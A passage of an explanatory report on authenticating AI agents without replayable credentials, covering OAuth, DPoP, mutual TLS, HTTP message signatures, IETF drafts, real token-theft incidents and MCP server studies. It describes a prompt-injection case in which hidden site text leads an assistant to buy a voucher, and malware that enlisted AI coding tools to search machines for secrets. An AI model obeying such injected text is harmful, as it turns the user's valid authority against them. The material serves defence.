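# Authenticating AI agents on a user's device without replayable credentials

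## What must an agent prove when it acts for someone?

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, carries out the actions the model selects, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. Many agents run on the laptop or phone of their user, the person they act for. Most tasks worth delegating require the agent to send requests to a service, which is a remote party such as a shop, a mail host or a bank. The service receives only a message from somewhere on the internet, and has to work out who sent it and whether to act on it.

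For most of the web's history, programs have authenticated by sending a secret with the request: a password, an API key (a long random string that a service gives to a developer) or a session cookie (a string that a browser stores after login). Anyone who copies the secret can send it too. Authentication without replayable credentials replaces the secret with a proof that the service can check but an eavesdropper cannot reuse. Most of the cryptography is decades old, but AI agents are a newer kind of caller. An agent picks its own next step, is influenced by whatever text it has just read, and often runs on a machine that only its owner maintains.

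Suppose Mara asks the assistant on her laptop to buy her a train ticket for at most 120 euros. The assistant starts a sub-agent, an agent launched by another agent to do part of its task, to search for fares. The sub-agent visits several travel sites and reports back. The assistant then sends an order to a ticket seller it has never dealt with.

### The ticket seller's questions

The seller may care which product is calling. If it turns away automated buyers in general but has an arrangement with the company behind Mara's assistant, it only needs to know the product's name. But the same product runs on many laptops, and a thief may control one of the copies. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent product, and a seller that wants to block one misbehaving buyer without blocking the others has to tell instances apart. Standards writers usually call a program that needs an identity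 a "workload", a term that blurs this distinction. The March 2026 architecture draft by Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, listed in Potaroo's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose and may comprise several running instances. An identifier for a workload can therefore refer to Mara's copy alone or to every copy, depending on how finely its issuer divides them.

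Identifying which copy of the agent is placing the order doesn't establish whom it is acting for. Mara's partner may use the same laptop, and some agents act for a company or only for themselves. The seller needs to know that the order is for Mara because it is about to charge a card and print a name on a ticket.

The seller also needs to know how much of Mara's authority the caller has. Mara can buy a season pass, cancel old bookings and change the address on her account. She gave the assistant permission to buy one ticket for up to 120 euros, and the sub-agent that searches for fares doesn't need to be able to buy anything. A seller that treats every request made in Mara's name as her own lets both programs do everything she can. Karthik Rampalli described a version of this problem in July 2026 at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical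 standards. According to the IETF session notes, he complained that sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that launched them, so every request looks to the service as if it came from the parent agent.

The instructions an agent is following are much harder to put into a credential. Mara typed one sentence, but by the time the order goes out, the model has also read the assistant's built-in instructions, the sub-agent's report and text from several travel sites. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), an IETF draft that much of the later discussion builds on, calls the task an agent receives a "mission". According to the draft, a mission typically arrives in natural language, and the step that turns it into concrete access requests is outside the specification. So a credential may show the seller that the assistant is allowed to spend 120 euros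 on a ticket, but the seller cannot learn from it whether Mara wanted a refundable fare, or whether the choice of train came from her or from an advertisement.

### Secrets, signatures and nonces

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. At an interim meeting in June 2026, the draft's proponents argued that identity has to be established before anyone can reason about authorization (IETF, 2026, minutes). The ticket example supports this, since a limit of 120 euros has to attach to an identifiable caller. Authentication does not depend on authorization in the same way, because a seller can have perfect proof that it is talking to the instance on Mara's laptop without knowing anything about her budget.

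API keys and session cookies are bearer credentials, secrets that work for anyone who holds a copy. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because such a key has no cryptographic tie to its holder, conveys no identity, is usually long-lived and is awkward to replace. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), which describes a competing design, adds that if people must copy a secret to wherever the software runs, someone will eventually copy it to a place where it should not be. On a laptop, that could be a settings file, a backup or a screenshot in a support ticket.

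Public-key signatures remove the need to send the secret at all. The agent generates two linked numbers, a private key $sk$ that it keeps and a public key $pk$ that it can show to anyone. From the private key and a message $m$ it computes a signature

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m),$$

and the service runs a check, $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, s)$, which comes out true or false. Anyone with the public key can run the check. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after collecting thousands of signatures on old ones. If $m$ is an order for one ticket at 118 euros and someone on the way changes the price to 218, the check fails.

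A signature is still a string, though, and strings can be copied. Suppose a thief records Mara's signed order and sends it again unchanged. The message is the same, the signature still fits, and the seller sells a second ticket. Sending a captured message or credential again so that the receiver accepts it a second time is a replay attack, and the standard defence is a nonce, a value used once. The seller picks a fresh random $n$ and sends it to the agent, and the agent returns

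$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, n \,\|\, m),$$

where the bars mean that it signs the nonce and the order joined together. The seller then crosses $n$ off. A recording of this exchange is worthless the next day, because the seller will ask about a different $n$. This pattern is challenge-response, and what it yields is proof of possession: evidence that the sender controls a private key, given without revealing the key. Working protocols vary the recipe, sometimes to save the extra round trip, and the construction of such proofs needs a discussion of its own.

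Proof of possession shows the seller only that the caller holds the private half of some key, and anybody can generate a key in a few milliseconds. The seller can take the key to mean "the assistant on Mara's laptop" only if someone it trusts says so. This is the role of an agent provider, which enrols an agent instance and vouches for its key, normally by signing a short-lived statement that ties the public key to an identifier.

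### How OAuth divides the work

Authorization on the web mostly runs on OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. OAuth has a small cast. The client is the program that wants access, here Mara's assistant. The authorization server is the party that asks Mara for her approval and records it. The resource server is the service that holds what the client is after, here the ticket seller. Between them passes an access token, a credential from the authorization server that states what its holder may do at the service. In the flow that Kasselman and colleagues recommend when a user delegates to an agent, the steps go like this:

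1. The assistant sends Mara's browser to the authorization server with a description of the access it wants.
2. Mara logs in, preferably with a method that resists phishing such as a passkey, and approves the request.
3. The server sends a one-time code back to the assistant through the browser.
4. The assistant presents the code to the server and authenticates itself with its own credential.
5. The server issues an access token, and the assistant shows it to the ticket seller with the order.

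Mara and the assistant authenticate separately, Mara in step 2 and the assistant in step 4. Her password or passkey never reaches the assistant.

The token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed set of named statements called claims. The claim `client_id` identifies the agent, `sub` the user, `aud` (for audience) the service that should accept the token, and `scope` the permitted actions. These claims partly answer the seller's questions about which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority, but there is no standard claim for the instructions. Unless the authorization server ties it to a key, an OAuth access token is also a bearer credential, so the seller can learn exactly what the holder may do but not who the holder is.

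Hardt objects that an OAuth client has no identity of its own. Each authorization server issues its own client identifiers, so GitHub doesn't recognize one from Google. That was tolerable while a developer could register at each company's portal. But Mara's assistant found its ticket seller minutes ago, and no developer had registered it there. The AIMS draft offers a partial solution within OAuth. A client can publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its identifier, which a server can look up without prior arrangement. This solves the registration problem for a product, but it doesn't obviously distinguish Mara's copy from anyone else's.

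### Who might attack, and with what

Someone who reads logs sees messages after they have been sent. In an example from Kasselman and colleagues, a service passes an access token among its internal components, the token ends up in a log file or a crash dump, and an attacker takes it and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. The attacker doesn't need access to Mara's laptop. Thefts of this general kind are on record, and they are the main practical argument for proof of possession, because an attacker can't reuse the used nonces and old signatures in a log.

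A dishonest service is better placed, because the agent talks to it live. Suppose the sub-agent visits a dishonest travel site. If it sends the site a bearer token that the real ticket seller also accepts, the site can use the token there. If the sub-agent uses challenge-response, the site can try a relay attack, which means passing a fresh challenge or proof between two parties in real time so that the wrong party is accepted. The site opens its own connection to the real seller, receives a nonce, and presents it to the sub-agent as its own. The sub-agent signs the nonce, the site forwards the signature, and the seller admits the site as Mara's agent. This works even though the nonce is fresh and the private key never leaves the laptop. If the signed message had to name its recipient, the sub-agent would have signed "for the travel site", and the seller would have refused it. AIMS warns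 that signatures on individual messages do not by themselves tie the proof to the secure connection it travels over, and it tells implementers to allow for relay and replay. The usual mitigations it lists are short lifetimes, audience restrictions, nonce checks and signatures that cover the specific request.

Services can also misuse a genuine proof. If Mara's assistant shows the same public key to the ticket seller, a pharmacy and a newspaper, the three can combine their records into a profile of her. Linkability means that someone can tell two interactions came from the same agent or user. A permanent signing key links interactions more reliably than a cookie does, because the user can delete a cookie and other people cannot forge the key's signatures. Better authentication can therefore make the privacy problem worse, unless the design gives each service a different identifier or withholds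 some identifiers altogether.

Key theft occurs when malware on the laptop copies the private key. The thief can then answer every fresh challenge from any machine, with the right audience and a new nonce each time, until the credential that vouches for the key expires or somebody revokes it. Special hardware can hold the key in a form that software cannot read out. Kasselman and colleagues mention such storage as a way to lower the risk of theft but do not require it. Even with this hardware, malware can stay on the laptop and use the hardware to sign.

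The remaining attacker uses no key or token, only text. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will obey them. A travel site might contain a message to assistants, invisible to human visitors, that the cheapest fares require a gift voucher in a certain name. If Mara's assistant believes this and orders the voucher, the request comes from the right instance, with a valid token, a fresh nonce and a correct signature. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its valid authority for someone else's purpose. No check on the caller's identity will catch this, because the identity is correct.

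Two proposals limit the harm. The AIMS draft forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so injected text cannot make the model use them directly or disclose them. This prevents theft through the model but does little to prevent misuse, since the model can still have the surrounding program place the order. Bu (2026), replying on the IETF mailing list, suggested separating the component that uses credentials from the planner that reads natural language, and having that component enforce its own narrower policy. In Mara's case, it would enforce the rule "one train ticket, 120 euros at most" and reject the voucher even if the planner requested it. It would still allow a bad ticket at 119 euros. How much a manipulated agent can do depends much more on how narrowly its authority is defined than on how well it authenticates.

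### AIMS and AAuth

The Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, is a model that assembles agent authentication from existing standards and defines no new protocol. Pieter Kasselman of Defakto Security, Jeff Lombardo of AWS and two co-authors published the first version in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, the IETF's form for working documents, and authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined by the July revision. They argue that an agent is a workload like any other server program and needs the same layers: an identifier, a credential tied to it, a way to issue and renew the credential, authentication, authorization and monitoring, with policy and compliance running alongside. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo describes the motive as an "assembly gap", where others saw a gap in the standards. He sees the AIMS model arriving in practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, which already let workloads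 log in to their platforms without static API keys. These are real deployments, but they involve software calling AI and data platforms, which is quite different from an assistant on a private laptop calling a shop. In August, Carleton (2026) of Anthropic proposed a version of AIMS in *Workload Authorization Grant* for platforms that host many agent instances per customer, where a company also runs the machines.

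According to the IETF's notes on the July session, one participant withheld support, saying that the draft conflated definitions. Another did not believe that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret would count as one. An assistant that Mara downloaded from a website may be such a program. There was still enough support for the IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, to adopt the work, and by 9 September 2026 a group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' original. Adoption means that the group now controls the text and intends to finish it, but it does not make AIMS a standard.

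AAuth starts with the case of a machine that no company manages. Dick Hardt of Hellō argues that existing workload identity schemes operate inside one enterprise's zone of trust and don't help a developer's tool outside it or an agent that crosses between organizations. In his protocol, every agent instance has its own identifier and signing key and signs every request, and there are no bearer credentials. AIMS is less strict and includes a short-lived bearer token among the formats it lists. An agent doesn't need to register with a service beforehand, because its first signed call serves as registration. Hardt adds a "person server", chosen by Mara in our example, that vouches for whom the agent represents and handles her consent. He defines five modes of access that differ in the information the service receives, from the agent's identity alone to the person's identity together with a policy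 decision. The service receives the agent's identifier in only two of the five, so the ticket seller might learn that Mara consented to a purchase without learning which of her agents made it.

AAuth has much weaker standing than AIMS. Version 11, dated 25 September 2026, was still an individual draft. Hardt intends it for the IETF's standards track, but no working group had adopted it.

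## How are agents' credentials stolen and reused?

Three well-documented credential thefts between August 2025 and April 2026 involved AI agents. In two, an intruder took tokens from a company that ran agents for its customers. In the third, malware searched programmers' own machines.

### Tokens held by the company that runs the agent

Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, chiefly Salesforce, where many companies keep their client records. An attacker used such tokens to export large volumes of data from corporate Salesforce accounts from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), a report by Larsen, Lin and colleagues for Google's threat intelligence group. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations,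 according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). The attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the tokens were genuine.

Google's investigators think the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud access keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The attacker could therefore steal secrets unrelated to Drift if an employee had typed them into a customer record.

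On 20 August, twelve days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens and refresh tokens. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The revocation did not cover tokens for a separate email integration. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had taken those too and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked them and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. In September 2025, Salesloft published the security firm Mandiant's findings on the origin of the theft. The attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, from March to June, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens there.

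Context.ai's "AI Office Suite" let consumers use agents to create documents and act in their other applications. In its *Security Update* (2026), the company acknowledged that an intruder had entered its cloud environment in March 2026 and had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to credential-stealing malware that infected Context.ai around February.

The attacker used one of the tokens to get into the Google Workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the office suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee do so. According to Vercel's (2026) bulletin on the incident, the attacker took over the employee's Google account, moved from there into the employee's Vercel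 account, and eventually decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain API keys and database passwords. The attacker did not decrypt variables that customers had marked as sensitive.

Vercel doesn't say how many customers were affected, only that they were "a limited subset" and later a small number more. It estimates that the compromise of the office suite's Google app could affect hundreds of users across many organizations. Neither company says when the stolen token was used or revoked, so it is also unclear how long the token remained valid. Context.ai stopped the intrusion in March and closed the environment, but only concluded on 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the tokens had probably been stolen too. Closing the servers could not by itself cancel a copied token, because Google decides whether to accept it. Similarly, Vercel warns customers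 in its bulletin that deleting a project is not enough, because the keys stored in it may still give access to other systems.

Drift and the office suite each kept many customers' tokens in one place, so one break-in could expose all of them. Neither case involved an assistant on a private laptop. If Mara's assistant keeps her tokens on her own machine, they aren't stored with other customers' tokens, but their safety then depends on her laptop's security.

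### Secrets collected from developers' machines

Nx is a tool for building and managing large codebases that programmers install from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. In August 2025, the theft of one Nx credential made thousands of other thefts possible. According to the project's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), attackers exploited a weakness in Nx's automated build process to steal the token that authorized new releases on npm. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the theft to 24 August and the first malicious release to about fifty hours later. Over about four hours, the attackers published altered versions of Nx packages that searched users' systems for sensitive data and uploaded it to public pages on GitHub.

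Researchers quoted in *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* found that the malware in the packages looked for the configuration files and authentication tokens of AI command-line tools such as Claude, Gemini and Q. It also tried to have these tools search the machine for secrets. An agent that can read its user's files is useful to an attacker even if the attacker doesn't steal its token.

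According to figures from the security company Wiz, reported in SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined*, the first phase of the attack exposed more than 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files on 26 and 27 August. In a second phase, on 28 and 29 August, attackers used leaked GitHub tokens, affecting 480 accounts and 6,700 private repositories. A third phase exposed another 500 private repositories at a single organization.

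According to StepSecurity's timeline, npm removed the first set of malicious versions about two hours after the last one appeared, and GitHub hid the pages of stolen data early the next morning. That afternoon, npm stopped accepting publishing tokens for Nx and moved the packages to "trusted publishing", which ties a release to a named build process instead of a long-lived secret. But the second phase began the day after GitHub hid the pages, because people had already copied the stolen tokens, which still worked.

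How long the leaked tokens kept working depended heavily on who issued them. SecurityWeek reported that Wiz later found about 100 of the leaked npm tokens still valid, over 40% of those from the first phase, compared with 5% of the GitHub tokens. GitHub had revoked compromised credentials in bulk, which probably explains most of the difference. Leaked secrets can keep working for years if nobody revokes them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that more than 64% of the credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but whether a key still works is fairly simple to test.

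### Counting static keys in MCP servers

The incidents show what can happen to a copied credential, but not how many agents depend on credentials that can be copied. The best available counts concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, on the user's machine or over the internet. Using one may involve two credentials. If Mara's assistant looks up fares through an MCP server, the assistant may have to authenticate to the server, and the server may need its own API key for the fare database.

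The most quoted figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) and mostly concern the credentials an MCP server uses to access other services. Skverer collected the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them. He reports that 53% of servers used static API keys or access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read the key from an environment variable.

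These numbers are less precise than they look. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the sample is closer to 3,600 servers than to the 5,200 in the study's title. The classifier labeled 26.4% of servers "Unknown", and a README describes what a program requires, which may differ from what people run. Skverer's employer, Astrix, also sells credential security. Still, even if every "Unknown" server used OAuth, OAuth's share would be only about 35%, well below the share using static secrets.

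Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many services behind agents' tools do not support OAuth, so users have to supply a long-term API key, often through a configuration file. Its examples include the official MCP servers for Google Maps and GitLab. These files do leak, and GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in the MCP configuration files it examined, according to SecurityBrief US.

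Newer studies have contacted running servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each the opening message of the protocol, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They then recorded what each server required of a caller:

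| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Among servers that required authentication, OAuth and static secrets were about equally common. This result can't be compared with Skverer's 8.5% to show a rise, because Zhou and colleagues studied how callers authenticate to the MCP server, while Skverer mainly studied how the server authenticates to other systems. The 40% without authentication is probably less serious than it sounds, since most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. However, one gave any caller access to over 5,000 internal customer records.

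Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked data or account takeover. They chose servers that let new clients register automatically and that they could test from end to end, so the result may not hold for OAuth servers in general.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a newer preprint by an independent researcher, reports a July 2026 test of 414 internet-facing MCP servers. It found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with roughly 70% in the larger study. The 91.8% includes both servers with static keys and servers with no protection at all. A test that calls a server's tools also works best on servers that let anyone connect, which may explain part of the gap. Counts of MCP servers may also go out of date quickly, since 41.6% of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run had disappeared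 three days later.

### Agents that log in as their users

An agent can also use a person's credentials instead of its own. Mara could type her password for the ticket seller into the assistant, or let it use a browser in which she has already logged in. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, reports that people giving agents their personal and work credentials has quickly become "a common pattern". The post bases this on public comments and conversations with the industry, and gives no figures.

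If Mara shares her password, the seller cannot tell the assistant from her, and only the assistant enforces the limit of 120 euros. To shut the assistant out, she would have to change her password. NIST regards consumer agents as the harder case because a business has little or no control over the identity of an agent that a customer brings. The FIDO standards body is still at an early stage in its work on giving agents authenticators tied to a user's identity. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that credential sharing will continue to spread unless the secure method is also the easy one.

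According to the post, an agent that runs locally under the user's own account can impersonate the user and has broad access to the machine, where static credentials often sit in local files. The post recommends confining local agents, for example in a sandbox that limits what they can reach.

From 5 February to 2 April 2026, NIST sought comments on these problems through a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and whether to tie its identity to particular hardware. It planned a practical guide with example systems built from commercial products. The project starts with agents inside enterprises. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources at first and leaves individuals' agents to possible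 later work, so a shop deciding whether to trust Mara's assistant is unlikely to get an answer from the first phase.

### Would other credentials have stopped the thefts?

A short expiry time helps only if the token expires before the thief uses it and the thief cannot renew it. With key binding, a service accepts a token only with a signature from a particular private key. NIST's post says that one such method, DPoP, can prevent many kinds of token theft from succeeding, but it fails if the thief can also take the key or make the victim's machine sign. Narrower authority reduces what the thief gains but does not prevent theft. The answers in this table are analysis, not findings from the incident reports.

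| Credential stolen | Short expiry? | Key binding? | Narrower authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's customer tokens | Partly. Misuse lasted at least ten days, but a stolen refresh token could have extended access. | Only if Drift had kept the signing keys outside the cloud environment that the thief entered. | No, but a limit on bulk export would have greatly reduced the loss. |
| Context.ai users' tokens, including the one used against Vercel | Unknown, because the date of use is unknown. | Perhaps. The intruder was inside the cloud environment and might have reached the keys as well. | Very likely at Vercel, if the grant had excluded the access that led to the account takeover. |
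| Nx's publishing token | A one-hour token would have failed after fifty hours, but the attackers could have published sooner. | Probably, unless they could make the build process sign for them. | Only partly. Publishing was the token's purpose, though one token per package would have protected the others. |
| Nx users' GitHub tokens | Largely, for the second phase, which began a day or more after the first leaks. | Yes for tokens copied from public pages, unless the malware had also taken private keys from disk. | No, but access to one repository would have exposed only that repository. |

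## How can an agent prove it holds a key without sending a reusable secret?

Key binding makes a copied token useless without a signature from the matching private key. But the agent sends signatures often, and a thief may well capture some. Whether a captured signature is useful to the thief depends on what the agent signed and what the service checks.

Challenge-response gives the thief very little to work with. For Mara's ticket, it takes four steps:

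1. The assistant tells the ticket seller that it wants to place an order.
2. The seller generates a random nonce, stores it with a deadline (say, 60 seconds away) and sends it to the assistant.
3. The assistant signs the nonce together with the seller's name and the order, and sends the order and the signature.
4. The seller finds the nonce in its store, confirms that the deadline hasn't passed, checks the signature against the assistant's public key, and deletes the nonce.

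Besides making recordings useless, the nonce stops a thief from preparing signatures ahead of time, because it doesn't exist until the seller generates it. The seller must find and delete the nonce in a single operation. Otherwise, two copies of the order that arrive together might both pass.

The price is an extra round trip. If a message and its reply take 100 milliseconds, and a sub-agent makes 40 fare searches one after another, fetching a nonce for each search adds four seconds. To avoid this, the agent can choose the fresh values itself. It adds the current time $t$ and a random identifier $j$ to the message $m$, and sends everything at once with the signature

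$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, t \,\|\, j \,\|\, m).$$

The seller accepts the order if $t$ is recent and it hasn't seen $j$ before. The timestamp lets the seller delete old identifiers, which it would otherwise have to keep forever. This saves a round trip, but the seller depends on the agent's clock and has to keep a list of recently used identifiers.

### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the server proves its identity, with a certificate that ties its name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs a summary of the messages that set up the connection. Both sides contribute fresh random values to those messages, so the signature can't be reused on another connection. Mutual TLS therefore builds challenge-response into the connection setup. Once the connection is open, its encryption protects every request, including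 the body, and the client doesn't have to sign again.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, a February 2020 standard by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how an OAuth authorization server can tie an access token to the client's certificate. When the assistant presents the token, the ticket seller checks that the caller opened the connection with the same certificate. A thief who has only the token can't use it, because opening such a connection requires the certificate's private key.

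However, the assistant's connection often ends before it reaches the seller's application. Many sites sit behind a proxy, such as a load balancer or a content delivery network, which decrypts the request and opens a second connection to the application. The proxy can pass along the assistant's certificate, but the application has to rely on the proxy to report it accurately. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) notes that the same thing can happen at the client's end, where some networks use appliances that decrypt and inspect outgoing traffic.

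### DPoP, with one ticket order in full

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) moves the proof from the connection into the request. It was designed partly for browser applications, where client certificates are awkward to use, and for applications on a user's own device. With every request, the client sends a new "DPoP proof", a small JSON Web Token that it signs itself.

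Before it can order, the assistant needs an access token. It generates a key pair and attaches a DPoP proof to its token request. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the access token to identify the key its holder must use. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find other data with the same fingerprint.

At noon UTC on 7 October 2026, the assistant orders a ticket for 118 euros. It sends an HTTP `POST` request to `https://tickets.example/orders`, with the fare, the price and Mara's name in the body. The proof that goes with it has a header and a set of claims:

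```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { ...the assistant's public key... }
}
{
  "jti": "q7Yd0sXc41LmVw9T",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://tickets.example/orders",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "ath": "...hash of the access token..."
}
```

The header gives the type of the token, the signature algorithm and the public key. Among the claims, `jti` is the random identifier, `htm` the HTTP method, `htu` the address without any query string, and `iat` the time in seconds since the start of 1970. The assistant signs both parts with its private key and sends the proof in one HTTP header and the access token in another. The seller then checks the request:

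1. The request contains exactly one proof, of type `dpop+jwt`, with a public-key algorithm that the seller accepts.
2. The signature fits the public key in the proof.
3. `htm` and `htu` match the request that actually arrived.
4. `iat` is recent.
5. `ath` equals the hash of the access token that came with the request.
6. The hash of the public key in the proof equals the one in the access token.
7. If the seller keeps a list of used identifiers, `jti` isn't on it.
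8. The access token is valid and unexpired, and permits this purchase.

A valid signature in step 2 doesn't by itself show that the assistant signed the proof, because a thief could generate a key, put it in the proof and sign with it. The comparison in step 6 detects this. The `ath` check matters when an agent holds several tokens for one key. Without it, if the assistant had one token for Mara and another for her partner, a thief with both tokens could take a proof that the assistant made for Mara's token and send it with her partner's.

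A proof shows that the sender can use the key named in the token, and everything else the seller learns comes from the token. Fett and colleagues state that a proof does not authenticate the client and is not enough on its own to justify granting access.

The protection also depends on the service. A service that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token and ignore the claim that names the key. Fett and colleagues let clients send DPoP tokens to such services so that services can upgrade at different times, but they require any service that supports both kinds to refuse a DPoP token sent as a bearer token. If an older service accepts the assistant's token, a thief can still use a stolen copy there without proving possession of the key.

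DPoP can also protect OAuth refresh tokens and one-time authorization codes. If an application has no credential of its own, as is common for software on a user's device, the authorization server must tie its refresh token to the DPoP key. The assistant can also identify its key when it first sends Mara to log in, so that a thief who finds the one-time code in a log can't redeem it with a different key.

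### Signing chosen parts of a request

DPoP's short list of claims is deliberate. HTTP lets proxies reorder headers, add new ones and convert a message from one version of HTTP to another, so a signature over the raw bytes would often break on the way. DPoP avoids the problem by copying two facts about the request into the proof and signing those. Backman and colleagues take a more general approach, in which the signer chooses "covered components" from the message and writes them out in a standard form called the signature base. For Mara's order, it might look like this:

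```
"@method": POST
"@authority": tickets.example
"@path": /orders
"content-digest": sha-256=:HASH-OF-THE-BODY:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest");created=1791374400
```

The assistant signs this text but doesn't send it. The seller rebuilds it from the message it received and checks the signature against that version. The signature still verifies if a proxy adds a header, but not if the proxy rewrites the path. The last line of the text lists the covered components, so a thief can't drop one undetected.

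An HTTP message signature can cover the body only through a hash. The sender has to put that hash in the `Content-Digest` header and sign the header, and the seller has to hash the body it received and compare the two hashes. If the seller checks only the signature, a thief can replace the body, leave the header unchanged, and still pass the check.

This flexibility makes the method easy to misuse. Backman and colleagues note that a signature that covers no components would be valid for any message, and that an attacker can change whatever the signature leaves out. They therefore require each application to specify which components a signature must cover. They also warn developers to test with bad signatures as well as good ones, because a service that has stopped checking signatures appears to work normally as long as every request is genuine.

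The IETF's WIMSE group is drafting another form, the Workload Proof Token. It accompanies a Workload Identity Token, a credential that ties an agent's identifier to its public key. The agent signs the proof token, which contains the intended audience, an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the proof can also include hashes of other tokens, which ties it to a particular authorization. The format resembles DPoP's but doesn't depend on HTTP, so an agent could use it over a message queue such as Kafka.

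| | Mutual TLS | DPoP | HTTP Message Signatures | WIMSE proof token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Protected by the connection | Yes | If chosen | Not among the main claims |
| Host | Yes, through the server's certificate | Yes | If chosen | Yes, as the audience |
| Path | Protected by the connection | Yes, without the query | If chosen | Only if the audience includes it |
| Body | Protected by the connection | No | Through a hash, if chosen | Not among the main claims |
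| Token | The access token names the certificate | Yes, by hash | If the signature covers its header | Yes, by hash |
| Connection | Yes | No | No | No |
| Survives a proxy that decrypts traffic | No | Yes, if the service knows the original address | Yes, if the proxy leaves the covered parts intact | Yes |
| What the service must remember to catch repeats | Nothing per request | Recent identifiers | Recent nonces or signatures | Recent identifiers |

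### What a thief can do with a captured order

Suppose a thief copies all of Mara's DPoP order, including the access token and the proof, from a log at the seller's proxy.

A thief's best chance of reusing a copied request is to resend it immediately. The address and token still match, the signature is still correct, and the timestamp is only a few seconds old. The seller can detect the repeat only by checking a list of used identifiers. Neither Fett and colleagues nor Hardt, in AAuth, requires the seller to keep that list, so a seller can follow either specification fully and still sell the thief a second ticket.

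If the thief waits, the timestamp becomes too old and the seller refuses the order without having to remember anything. Fett and colleagues let the service set the limit and suggest one on the order of seconds or minutes. AAuth's default is 60 seconds. A thief who reads yesterday's logs is therefore too late under either protocol, although the access token in those logs might still work at a service that accepts it without a proof.

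Sending the order to another host fails because the address in the proof doesn't match. This matters most when a service is dishonest. For example, a travel site that receives a proof from Mara's sub-agent can't use it at the ticket seller. An OAuth access token can already prevent this by naming the one service that should accept it, but Fett and colleagues report that many deployments have found such tokens "prohibitively cumbersome".

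DPoP is weakest against changes to the request body. The proof covers the method and the address but not the price or the passenger, so the thief can replace Mara's name with another and keep the proof. If the seller has already processed the original, it will reject the altered copy because the proof's identifier is already on its list. If the thief's version arrives first, the seller will accept it. Fett and colleagues left the body out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on TLS to protect it in transit. That is reasonable against someone listening on the network, but TLS can't protect the order inside a proxy that decrypts it. An HTTP message signature that covers the body's hash would fail if the thief changed even one character.

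None of these checks prevents an honest mistake, such as buying the same ticket twice. If the seller's reply gets lost, the assistant has no record of whether the purchase went through. The old proof may no longer work, so Fett and colleagues advise making a new one for every retry. The seller will accept the new proof and might sell a second ticket. To avoid this, the order needs a number that stays the same across retries.

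### The cost of remembering

A service that keeps every identifier until its proof expires needs room for about

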